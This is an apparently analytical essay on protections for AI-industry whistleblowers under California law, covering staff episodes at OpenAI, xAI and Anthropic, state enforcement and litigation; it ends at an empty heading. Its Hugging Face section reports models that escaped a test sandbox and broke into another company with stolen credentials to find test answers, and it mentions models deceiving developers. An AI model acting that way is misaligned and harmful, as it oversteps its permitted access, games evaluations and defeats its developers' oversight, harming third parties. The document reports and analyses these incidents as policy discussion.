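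Automation may increase some researchers' bargaining power, at least for a while. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. Someone who directs that much work well may be a greater loss to a developer than a researcher who did everything by hand. Bargaining power could therefore concentrate in a smaller group of senior people, and whether that made developers safer would depend heavily on what those people wanted.

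Automation could also reduce the bargaining power of the employees whose objections matter most for safety before it affects many of their colleagues. An engineer who writes code to serve models may keep her bargaining power longer than one who monitors training runs, because agents are much better at monitoring than at writing that code. But the engineer monitoring a run may be the first to notice that a model has started behaving strangely.

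Competition for well-known researchers suggests that this has not yet happened at the top of the profession. If it does, whistleblower law will matter more, because section 1102.5 protects an engineer even if her employer could replace her the next day. The law would still depend on an employee seeing the problem.

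## What happened when staff at AI developers spoke out

Since 2024, staff at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have spoken out in four episodes that attracted wide attention. Only some of them used a channel that California law protects, and no court appears to have ruled on how their employers treated them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, where he worked mainly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 and explained on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he thought the company was putting faster development ahead of safety. In a comment on May 11, he confirmed that he had refused to sign an exit agreement. The shares he expected to lose by refusing made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the press estimated their value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

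*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that advises AI insiders, describes the terms Kokotajlo turned down when he left OpenAI. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them. The secrecy protected the arrangement, because people who had signed could not warn colleagues who were about to leave. Outsiders learned of it only after Kokotajlo refused to sign.

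OpenAI backed down within a day of the first detailed report, which Vox published on May 17. The report's author, Kelsey Piper, later said that OpenAI had contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. On May 18, Sam Altman wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested shares. He apologised and said he had not known that the agreements contained such a threat. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the terms and approved them. OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled vested shares and never would. It also promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and to release most of the people who had already signed one. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his shares, though he had been willing to lose them.

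California's whistleblower law had little to do with this outcome. Section 1102.5 did not protect Kokotajlo because he addressed the public, not the government or a manager, and was not reporting a violation of a particular law. He was still bound by the confidentiality promise he made when he joined, and he said that he was not completely free to speak. AIWI notes that the exit terms may not have been valid, but an employee would have had to risk a large amount of money to find out.

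In July 2024, some OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the agreements illegally stopped employees from warning regulators. Nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted. Also in July, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and stressed that the public had to be able to trust the company's employment practices (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

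In July 2024, after people noticed similar terms in Anthropic's severance agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce those already signed. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns that October. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, but AIWI doubts that its protections are legally binding.

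Kokotajlo's case is one of the clearest examples of one employee changing a developer's conduct. But the change affected only what former staff may say, not how OpenAI tests or releases its models. It also depended on the company's promises. Lawfare, a legal publication that AIWI quotes, observed that the law still allowed any developer to propose similar terms. SB 53 has since closed part of that gap by barring frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General. A developer can still ask for a promise not to criticise it in public, the promise Kokotajlo refused to make.

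Several people who spoke out still work in AI. Of the seven who signed the June 2024 open letter by name, Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leading position within months. On June 9, 2026, he sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained inside the company about the lack of safety work on the Grok chatbot. He says that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected Kim's proposals.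 He alleges that Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

All of this is Kim's account. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and neither seems to have given a public reason for the dismissal.

Kim cannot easily rely on SB 53, because its protections took effect in January 2026 and courts normally judge a dismissal by the law in force at the time. He accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. The retaliation claim most likely rests on section 1102.5, which already protected complaints to a supervisor. The wrongful discharge claim is probably the older one, created by courts, for dismissals that violate public policy.

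Section 1102.5 protects only reports of illegal conduct, and Kim's lawyers seem to have written the complaint with that in mind. They say he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* also lists discriminatory bias among his concerns.

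The complaint about bias may be stronger in court than the one about weapons, although weapons are the greater danger. Laws against discrimination are old and detailed, so Kim may be able to name one that he reasonably thought Grok would cause xAI to break. In September 2025, California had no law that required a developer to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon. xAI could also argue that Kim was predicting violations, whereas the statute protects information about a violation. He might reply that some violations had already happened, or that he had refused to take part in illegal acts, a refusal that section 1102.5 also protects.

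If Kim gets past that point, the rules on who must prove what are fairly favourable to him, especially if he made one of his complaints in the 90 days before his dismissal.

Kim might have had a simpler case if Ba had fired him a few months later. If his job included managing catastrophic risks, SB 53 would have protected a well-founded warning that Grok could help someone make a weapon capable of killing thousands, even if xAI was breaking no law. His complaints about bias would still have depended on section 1102.5.

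Kim lost his job, but in June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, announced him as its new president. There is no public sign that xAI changed its practices because of his complaints. By early December there seemed to be no public ruling or settlement in the lawsuit. If it reaches judgment, it will probably be one of the first tests of how section 1102.5 applies to warnings about what an AI model might do.

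### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his main charge, that both companies cared more about beating each other to the most advanced model than about safety. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also said executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press but expressed the same fear in private.

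His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days later, the count for the main post had passed 150 million, according to Fortune reporter Forlini (2026), who complained that he never said what anyone should do about the danger.

Coxon disclosed very little that was new, and he did not describe a secret test or accuse Anthropic of breaking a law. Lichtenberg (2026), also writing in Fortune, counted at least four earlier times since 2023 that more senior people had said much the same, and attributed the difference to the post's reach and the political moment. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. NPR later reported that the worst of these incidents, a break-in at the software company Hugging Face, had contributed to Coxon's decision to leave.

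People may also have believed Coxon because he had given up his shares. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. That addressed a common suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make them seem powerful.

Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require an off switch in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar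 announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and introduced it later that month. It has not become law.

Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually hurt the credibility of the people who make them.

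It is hard to say how much of this activity Coxon caused, but he probably did more to bring existing proposals to public attention than to create new ones. Senator Ted Cruz responded to the uproar by mentioning a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it for some time. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin had asked Coxon to testify on October 5 as the council considered its own AI bills.

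The effect on the companies is just as uncertain. Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation. It had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, and in September it said it would let outside evaluators check its safety practices. Altman said on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. The timing suggests that public pressure played some part, but both companies already had a strong reason to act after the summer's break-ins.

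No whistleblower statute protected Coxon's post, because he addressed it to the public. He had no retaliation claim either, since he resigned and nobody had punished him. Two other factors may have protected him more. First, a severance agreement of the kind Anthropic used before June 2024 might have required him to promise not to criticise the company. Anthropic had removed that term after the controversy over OpenAI's agreements, so Kokotajlo's refusal may have made it easier for Coxon to speak. Second, Coxon stated opinions without giving technical details, so Anthropic would have had little basis for a trade secret claim.

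California's ban on non-competes did not matter to Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry, but it might matter to someone who wanted to give the same warning and then keep working in AI.

Colleagues who supported Coxon without resigning risked being fired. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. Samuel Marks, another employee, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within a few years. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 do not protect posts like these. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities. They might cover a public call for regulation, but they less clearly cover a bare prediction of catastrophe. Hubinger and Marks probably relied more on their own standing, and on the harm to Anthropic's reputation if it fired them that week, than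 on these laws.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two outside groups to examine its internal records: METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The groups had six days, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was their technical contact. METR published its findings on August 26 in a report titled "Brief independent investigation..." (as cited in a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

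Many safety researchers thought the groups had too little time and access. In a September 9 letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had supplied data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests. The letter cites a post by Korbak on X.

Around October 1, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early press reports said OpenAI suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On October 8 the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leadership, and each described the dismissal on X. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their accounts.

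Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also includes his reply that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

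Wang's account differs in that it involves no outside group. She said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for such a slowdown.

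OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

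The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, though Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the design of the company's infrastructure. METR, which might know what Korbak told it, declined to comment. Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule, and a manager who already finds him troublesome can use the breach against him when the company would have overlooked it in anyone else.

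Charlie Bullock of LawAI gave the best-known legal analysis while the researchers were still silent. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes his view that California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety group and thought that probably no law should. He added that the lack of legal protection did not make the dismissals right, and that he would wait for more facts.

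Bullock's reading of the statutes is correct. The researchers' position resembles that of Frank, the San Francisco evaluator who lost his protection by sending virus results to a private safety group. Korbak has a better moral case than Frank, because OpenAI had brought METR in and made him METR's contact. Legally, that might defeat a claim that he broke his confidentiality agreement, but an employer can dismiss an at-will employee for following its instructions unless some law protects the act. Section 1102.5 protects reports to a colleague with authority to investigate, but METR's staff are not OpenAI employees, even though OpenAI had permitted their investigation.

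The three might still have a claim if they had also complained internally. If one of them had told a manager that OpenAI broke SB 53 by describing an incident inaccurately, the law would protect that report, whatever the employee later said to METR. If the report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired the employee anyway for mishandling information. The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, but they have not publicly described a complaint that clearly qualifies under either statute.

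Whether the law should protect such contact is harder to decide than Bullock's brief comment suggests. The worry that an employee could pass secrets to a rival is much weaker when the developer has chosen the recipient and can require it to keep them confidential. An evaluator with six days to examine a large company also depends heavily on what the company's staff are willing to explain. Legislators could protect truthful answers to a developer-appointed evaluator about the subject of the investigation, without protecting anything an employee sends to other groups.

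The dismissals may have changed that willingness more than anything else. The researchers warned that the firings had already made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators, and nothing public shows that it has ended its work with METR. But an employee who takes over Korbak's role will probably be more careful than the rules require, because OpenAI fired the last person in it and she does not know which conversation broke the rules.

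Casar called the dismissals outrageous and said they looked like the firing of whistleblowers. But by early December, there seemed to be no public lawsuit, settlement or official finding about them.

### Thirty older cases

Four episodes are too few to show how often employers retaliate or what makes people speak out. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for patterns in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports, and recorded up to 58 facts. They reported rates as ranges when some cases were unclear. For example, they found retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule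 it out in three more, so they put the rate at 57% to 67%.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80% of those were executives or mid-level staff. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. A grudge played a part in at least a third of cases, and the prospect of money in 27%.

Employers unfairly dismissed the whistleblower in 20% to 30% of cases, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged about half the careers in the sample (43% to 57%) but helped at least 17%. Kim's career would be hard to put in either group, because Kim was dismissed but later became president of a non-profit.

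Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside it. A law that protects internal reports therefore covers many people at the start, but they may lose that protection if nobody listens and they turn to someone the law does not list, who in the AI industry may well be a journalist or a safety group.

Beri and Baker also recorded what had discouraged people before they spoke. People feared retaliation in at least 43% of cases, faced social pressure in at least 47%, and doubted that anyone would act on their report in at least 40%. Better protection from dismissal addresses only the fear of retaliation. Social pressure may be unusually strong among AI researchers because so many work, live and socialise with one another in San Francisco.

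Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does with awards of 10% to 30%. This would do little under SB 53 as it stands, because the maximum penalty is $1 million. A 30% award would be $300,000, less than a fifth of the value of the shares Kokotajlo put at risk. Beri and Baker acknowledge that penalties have to be large for rewards to work, and suggest a higher share for AI employees, who may be giving up very well-paid careers.

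The sample has serious limits, and Beri and Baker describe most of them. It includes only people who got a report heard, so it cannot show how they differ from those who failed or kept quiet. Famous cases are more dramatic than ordinary ones and less likely to involve an anonymous source. Only four of the 30 people sought anonymity, probably a far smaller share than among whistleblowers in general. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, many times more than Anthropic had in January 2026, and it is much easier to stay anonymous in a company of that size.

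### Whether AI staff trust the channels they have

If people stay quiet because they doubt anyone will act, a reporting channel is useful only when employees know about it and trust it. Published policies give a rough idea of what companies offer. AIWI cites the January 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers. One measure is whether a company has clearly said that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements do not prevent reports about safety. Anthropic scored ten out of ten, and OpenAI and Google scored seven. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero.

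OpenAI was then the only major developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Nine months later, it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and they disputed its reasons. Evidently, employees and managers can still disagree about what a written policy allows. The low scores are hard to interpret because a company can run a decent internal reporting channel without publishing anything about it.

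Employees' actions may be better evidence of their trust than their companies' publications. Four anonymous signatories of the 2024 open letter were working at OpenAI at the time. In 2026, Hubinger and Marks criticised the whole industry, including their own employer, under their own names. Staff may have become more confident in the meantime, or people at Anthropic may feel safer than people at OpenAI did in 2024. Agreeing with someone who already has an audience of 100 million is also less risky than speaking first.

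### The reports nobody hears about

Three of the four AI episodes became public because an employee spoke publicly or sued, and the fourth because The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals at OpenAI. An employee whose complaint leads to a proper test has no reason to go public or sue, and journalists have no dismissal to report. SB 53 makes such complaints even less likely to become public, because it lets covered employees at large developers report anonymously within the company and keeps their reports to the Attorney General out of public records.

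Suppose 40 evaluators at a developer each report a problem in one year. Managers fix 30 of the problems, ignore eight, and fire the two evaluators who reported the others. Both sue. A newspaper reader would know of only two reports, both of which ended in dismissal, although the developer fired only one in 20 of the evaluators who reported problems. If the company had instead paid the two evaluators to settle before they sued, the reader would know of no dismissals.

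Public cases also give a distorted picture of what speaking out achieves. OpenAI changed its exit agreements publicly and within days. If an engineer persuades her manager to delay a release by a month, outsiders see only the eventual release. The law may even work without anyone making a report, if a manager runs the full three weeks of tests because he knows an evaluator could write to the Attorney General.

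Public cases are more useful for testing sweeping claims. The later careers of Saunders and Ziegler show that speaking out does not always end a career in AI. The dismissals at OpenAI show that a researcher can lose his job over conversations with an evaluator his employer invited in, and still have no obvious claim under California's whistleblower statutes. But public cases cannot show how often employees stay silent. If a year passes under SB 53 without a public complaint, managers may have fixed everything staff reported, or staff may have been too afraid to report anything.

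## What the state does with what employees report

From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to produce an annual report with anonymised totals for the reports he has reviewed from covered employees. Outsiders should then at least learn how many people report dangers to the state. The totals will not show whether any developer became safer, which depends on what officials can do with a report.

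### After the call

The Attorney General's hotline is mainly a referral service. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has to refer each call to the appropriate government authority, which reviews it and may investigate. No agency licenses or inspects frontier models, so a call about one will probably stay with the Attorney General's own lawyers, who enforce SB 53. They have no deadline for reviewing it and no duty to tell the caller what they decided. A large developer has to give monthly updates to employees who report through its internal channel, so an employee might hear more from the company they are reporting than from the state.

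Ruth also can't be sure of staying anonymous. The Labor Code requires officials to protect a hotline caller's identity during their first review, so the Institute overstates the risk for hotline callers when it writes that neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services has to keep a report confidential. But if the state later sues the developer, it may need her as a witness, and the company would then find out who she is.

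Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An employee can use the portal too, but section 1102.5 protects her only if she is reporting a violation of law.

Starting in 2027, the Office must publish its findings about these incidents each year in a report to the Legislature and the Governor. Johnson (2025) pointed out in CalMatters that the reports will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models caused concern. The Office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the act. The reports may reveal trends, but a legislator who reads that three models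 deceived their developers will not know which companies to question.

### Dangers that break no law

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that violates SB 53, but he has no clear mandate to intervene if the dangerous conduct is legal. The Institute finds that the Office of Emergency Services also has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

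The Attorney General can still investigate, because California law lets him subpoena documents and testimony on matters within his jurisdiction before he has proved that anyone broke the law. Suppose Ruth tells him that weak security would let an outsider steal a model that can design a virus. He could demand the company's security audits and compare them with its public statements. If the company had called its security strong, he might have a case against it for making a false statement. If its statements had been accurate, he would need another legal basis.

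One possibility is *public nuisance*, an old claim against conduct that harms a whole community or a large part of it. A court can order such conduct to stop even if no specific statute forbids it. Attorney General Rob Bonta is using this claim against OpenAI, but over attacks that have already happened. A court would probably be more reluctant to restrict a model that has harmed nobody.

It is unclear whether Bonta's office has enough people for this work. The Criterion AI, a commentary site, cites a February 2026 Reuters interview in which he said he was building a programme for AI oversight and accountability. His office was then investigating xAI over sexual images made with Grok. His complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides himself, which suggests a serious commitment to one case. But the work also includes judging whether a biological test was adequate, and the Institute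 thinks both state offices still need access to specialists.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from outside the accused company. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

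OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, though OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously.

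The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December, no penalty or lawsuit over the release seemed to be public.

The Midas Project made its accusation from published documents, but it would need an insider to prove some of it. An employee might know whether OpenAI had always read the framework this way or adopted the reading when the model scored "high". If she had reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework, section 1102.5 would protect her if she told the Attorney General, regardless of her job. The dispute also shows that a loosely worded promise is hard to enforce.

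### What an employee could have reported about Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, the models were supposed to stay in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from the internet except for one service that fetched software. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

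The state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). There were no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so most of the act's definition of a critical safety incident clearly did not apply.

It is less clear whether the part about models that deceive their developers applies, because it requires no injury. KQED reports that the act excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to produce that deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not deceiving anyone, and neither reading is obviously wrong.

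An employee could have reported more than the company had to. Before the attack, a covered employee who knew the sandbox was weak could have warned the Attorney General, a federal authority or her manager of a catastrophic risk. The definition of that term covers models that escape and hack on their own, but she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that one such attack might cause more than $1 billion in damage. That is plausible for models that can break into other companies, but many engineers would hesitate to put it in writing.

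An employee outside the covered group would have needed to report a violation of law to be protected. After the attack, she might have reported that OpenAI had missed SB 53's 15-day deadline. Even if the state is right that no deadline applied, section 1102.5 would protect her if her mistake was reasonable. It was easier to argue in July that the mistake was reasonable than it is now that the state has published its view.

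She might also have suspected a computer crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion deliberately, it would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act punishes intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in. The company may well have committed no crime, but the employee would again need only a reasonable belief that it had.

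But employees can only report problems they notice. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If OpenAI's monitoring failed and no person was reading the logs, there may have been no employee who knew of the problem and could have reported it under the law's protection.

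### The subpoena and the lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. On October 1, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena the day before. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

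On November 16 the California Attorney General sued OpenAI in San Francisco for public nuisance and unfair competition. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about.

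OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. The case has just begun, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

Nothing public shows that a whistleblower contributed. The complaint's most striking claim, that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, came from the company's admission to the state. The complaint also quotes current and former employees, but only about the general danger of losing control of AI, not about what happened in the tests. A tip could still have helped without anyone outside the office knowing, because SB 53 keeps whistleblowers' reports out of public records.

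If OpenAI is withholding incidents, as Bonta alleges, an employee who knows about them would be especially useful now because she could tell his lawyers which records to demand. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she reasonably believed that what she reported showed a violation. But that protection may not reassure an employee who watched OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers that autumn.

Alabama tried a more direct way to find insiders. Gizmodo (2026) reported that the state's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of anyone who had raised concerns about the training before the incident, with a deadline of September 14. A state that has those names doesn't have to wait for someone to call a hotline. But the employees haven't chosen to come forward, and their employer learns that investigators are interested in them.

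### Requests, new laws and another lawsuit

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that on August 21 OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposed requirement would fit the Hugging Face attack closely because it doesn't depend on deaths or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

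If the law required monitoring, any employee could report a failure to monitor under section 1102.5. The request might therefore have increased protection for OpenAI's staff, though it didn't mention them. But it came ten days before the legislative session ended, and no such amendment seems to have passed. Legislators can take it up in the new session beginning December 7. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, according to Pho, he was saying Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047.

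Newsom did sign other bills that September. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AB 1405 and SB 813 create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. Auditors could find some problems that now come to light only if an employee speaks up. They would still need staff to explain what they see, and neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 clearly protects an employee who speaks frankly to a private auditor.

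SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30 after vetoing a different version in 2025, applies to employers in general and forbids them to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) also describes a ban on using such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it. An AI developer is unusually well equipped to do this, since it could have a model search staff messages for the likely author of an anonymous safety report. Section 1102.5 already forbids punishing someone on suspicion of reporting a violation, but the new law also addresses the method. No bill Newsom signed in 2026 seems to have extended SB 53's protections to contractors or to employees like Omar, the app engineer.

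A coalition of advocacy groups instead sued five companies on November 12, four days before Bonta sued, to halt further development of their models, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The coalition argues that the companies cannot reliably control their systems, and relies heavily on the companies' own public warnings and on press reports of escaped agents.

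This case is also at its first stage. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct. California's Supreme Court has allowed an organisation to meet that test by showing it had diverted staff and resources to respond, so the groups may succeed on this point. Persuading a judge to freeze the development of frontier AI will be much harder. If the case survives, the plaintiffs could question employees under oath. An employee who secretly sends them documents before then has no protection under section 1102.5 or SB 53, because the groups are not a government agency.

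### The threat from Washington

All of this assumes that California can keep its own AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Bonta wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ban, according to the California Attorney General's Office, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to identify state AI laws they considered too burdensome and to consider withholding some federal grants from the states that have them. The order cannot itself override SB 53, because only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a federal rule authorised by Congress can override a state statute. The safety framework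 that Trump agreed with developers in September 2026 relies on self-regulation, so it doesn't displace state law either.

Companies can also challenge state laws in court. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* describes xAI's lawsuit against a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In April 2026, xAI also brought a constitutional challenge to Colorado's AI Act. Neither case concerns SB 53, but a ruling that a state may not force a developer to publish such information could threaten SB 53's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. It would threaten a rule against firing whistleblowers much less, because that rule doesn't require the company to publish anything.

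Congress remains the greater danger to SB 53. Barmann reported in November that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it will lapse in January 2027 if it doesn't pass by then, though sponsors can reintroduce it.

Under the text published by Counsel Stack, SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead. This affects only incident reports, so the safety frameworks and the protections for staff stay in place.

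### What would survive preemption

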